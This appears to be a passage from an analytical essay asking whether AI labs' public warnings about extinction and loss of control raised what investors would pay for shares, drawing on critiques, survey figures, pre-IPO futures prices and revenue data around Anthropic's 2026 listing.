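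Warning of danger also had drawbacks for the labs. Gavin Baker, an investor in Safe Superintelligence, blames Amodei for adding to public hostility that makes it harder to build data centres and do business. Amodei replied that the main cause was a lack of trust, and that the industry had not yet delivered the benefits it promised. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* supports him to some extent, since Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres well before they heard much about extinction. But within about a day and a half of Coxon's post, members of Congress from both parties were calling for restrictions, including Ted Cruz, who had been one of the most vocal advocates of beating China. *Behind the Curtain* describes the labs as "in full panic". This reaction came two months before a share sale, which makes it less likely that the warnings were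 intended as marketing.

The *Miami Herald*'s writer proposed to judge whether the language about slowing down was sincere by checking whether it appeared in the prospectus. That test cannot work, because lawyers want such warnings in a prospectus whether or not anyone believes them.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report about its pickup trucks bursting into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while less cautious car makers exist. He argues that AI companies must stop immediately and try to stop everyone else if they believe their warnings, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

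Newport leaves out a third possibility, which Coxon described at Anthropic. People there believe the danger is real, expect someone less careful to build the technology if they stop, and conclude that they should get there first. This reasoning may be wrong, and it is certainly convenient for people who own shares. But people can sincerely hold it, and the models of AI races show how it can lead each lab to continue even when all of them would prefer to stop. The Ford comparison doesn't fit this reasoning, because a lab that stopped could still be harmed by a rival's AI, while Ford would not be harmed by a rival's defective truck.

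Newport also offers no evidence that the warnings enrich shareholders. He infers that they do from the companies' decision to publish them, so his argument is mostly about ethics.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives the most developed theory of how warnings of danger could attract investment. It distinguishes ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date. According to the paper, nobody can check such a promise, and the uncertainty keeps the money coming. The paper describes venture capital as speculative in four ways: it imagines future industries, funds companies without profits, bets on technology that does not exist yet, and backs projects that claim to protect humanity. The last of these lets investors see an extreme risk as a moral duty.

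Warnings would then have an effect that the payoff formula leaves out, because an investor who feels responsible for humanity's survival might accept a lower return. This explanation fits Jaan Tallinn's early investment in Anthropic better than it fits the purchases of 2026, when analysts were asking about revenue. The dates have also become less vague. OpenAI has named March 2028 for its automated researcher, so people will be able to check whether it arrives by then. Belsunces Gonçalves analyses the statements of AI leaders and does not measure what investors paid, so the paper explains how deep hype could raise prices but does not show that it did.

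People with nothing to sell have held the same beliefs, which is a difficulty for all four accusations. Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all wrote about human extinction before any frontier lab existed, so the companies did not invent the fear, although they can choose when to talk about it. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated 10% to 20%.

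A sincere warning may influence investors more, because people discount what a company says about its own product. Coxon had given up shares to speak, so an investor had more reason to believe him about how powerful the models were becoming than to believe a company's blog post. Someone trying to stop the race could therefore make winning it look more valuable, as Altman credited Yudkowsky with doing. Whether a warning has this effect depends on the product of *p* and *s*, not on the speaker's motives.

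### Prices around the warnings

An event study compares how much a price moves around an announcement with how much it moves on ordinary days. Nobody appears to have published one for 4 June or 8 September, and the available prices are poorly suited to one.

Anthropic's shares were not yet on an exchange, but traders could buy perpetual futures, contracts that follow a company's estimated value without giving the buyer any shares. Binance listed one on 2 June, hours after Anthropic announced its filing, according to DefiLlama's *The rise of HIP-3 pre-IPO markets, and how to price them*. The contract had traded for only two days when Anthropic published its warning, too short a time to establish what a normal day's trading looked like.

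The contracts sometimes moved more on trivial events than on important ones. In mid-June the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their safeguards, according to CoinDesk's *Anthropic's pre-IPO shares fall* (2026). One contract dropped 3.7%, to about $1,627 (Malwa, *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*). Ten days later another contract fell about 7% within a day of its launch on the exchange Coinbase, according to Yellow's *Is The Anthropic Perp Sell-Off A Warning For Pre-IPO Crypto Bets?*. In May a contract on SpaceX had lost 45% in half an hour because a data feed mishandled a stock split.

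Anthropic's implied valuation also varied between markets. Around the end of August, the average contract implied $1.96 trillion, while private sales of existing shares implied $1.38 trillion. That 42% gap is much larger than any effect one would expect from a warning. The private sales were a weak guide too, because few owners wanted to sell. Quartz (2026) reported in July that completed deals were rare.

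Suppose a contract's price typically moves 5% a day for unrelated reasons. A single warning would have to move it about 10% for a researcher to be reasonably confident that the movement was not chance. If warnings raised the price by 2%, which at $1.96 trillion would be $39 billion, the researcher would need about 25 separate warnings to detect the effect.

The clearest price reaction to a dispute over safety came early in 2026, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after they failed to agree on terms for using Claude. Traders cut their estimate of Anthropic's value at listing from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then raised it back to $550 billion within a day or two. On the prediction market Polymarket, the chance of a valuation above $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%.

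Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* attributes the recovery mainly to the designation's narrow legal effect, and adds that the publicity had moved Claude from 120th place to first in Apple's app rankings. A principled stand can therefore hurt a company while also advertising it, and investors may need a few days to judge which effect matters more. But the dispute was about military contracts, so it is not a direct test of how investors respond to warnings about superintelligence.

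### Why warnings arrive with good news

Even with perfect price data, it would be hard to tell whether warnings raised what investors would pay, because the same event often produces a warning, a capability announcement and more revenue. When a lab trains a much better model, customers pay for it, and some of the people who built it become more frightened. The number of warnings and the company's value would then rise together even if no investor read the warnings.

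Both warnings came within days of other news. In June, Anthropic's filing, its research figures and its call for a pause came within four days. Coxon resigned two days after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his own concerns about self-improvement. On the day of the resignation, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models and said it was already training a much more powerful one. The next day Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, joined OpenAI's board. If AI valuations had jumped that week, any of these events could have been the cause.

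Revenue growth accounts for most of the longer trend. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, according to Kahn, who cites Bloomberg. At May's valuation multiple of 20.5 times revenue, the company would be worth $1.33 trillion, within 4% of the $1.38 trillion implied by private share sales. The June warning therefore seems to have had little lasting effect on that price, unless it raised revenue in the way Singh described.

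Comparing companies gives a similar result. Anthropic warned about loss of control more insistently than OpenAI did, but investors paid a lower multiple of its revenue in the spring. The two companies differ in many other ways, so the figures could hide a small premium for warnings, though they would be less likely to hide a large one.

The danger did not put buyers off at the listing, but they might have paid the same, or more, if Anthropic had never warned anyone. They paid $81.3 billion for shares even though the prospectus mentioned existential risk, and the shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, before closing at $97.17, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Anthropic's shares now trade on Nasdaq every working day, so researchers should be able to measure how the next prominent resignation affects the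 share price much better than they could measure the effect of Coxon's.

### What investors would have learned anyway

A warning can raise the payoff to racing only if investors learn something from it about the prize that they would not otherwise have known. By 2026 they probably had little left to learn this way. They could see Anthropic's sales, use Claude themselves, and hear at the roadshow that AI would soon make its own research discoveries. OpenAI had been publishing target dates for automated research since the previous autumn. Investors would have heard self-improvement presented as a promise even if nobody at either company had mentioned extinction.

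The warnings mattered more in 2010, when DeepMind had no results to show investors and found its first backers among people already discussing the dangers of AGI. Even then, the warnings most clearly affected who invested early, because progress in neural networks would soon have attracted money anyway.

However, investors could not learn the whole argument for racing from good results alone. Several labs with fast-growing revenue and models of similar quality look like a profitable, competitive industry. The belief that one lab may suddenly leave the others behind comes from a theory about self-improvement, and the people who did most to develop and spread that theory were trying to warn about it. Founders who had read their work later used the theory in pitches, as when Anthropic forecast in 2023 that the leaders would soon be too far ahead to catch. A new warning in 2026 may therefore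 have added almost nothing to what investors would pay, even if older warnings had helped form the beliefs of the people selling the shares.
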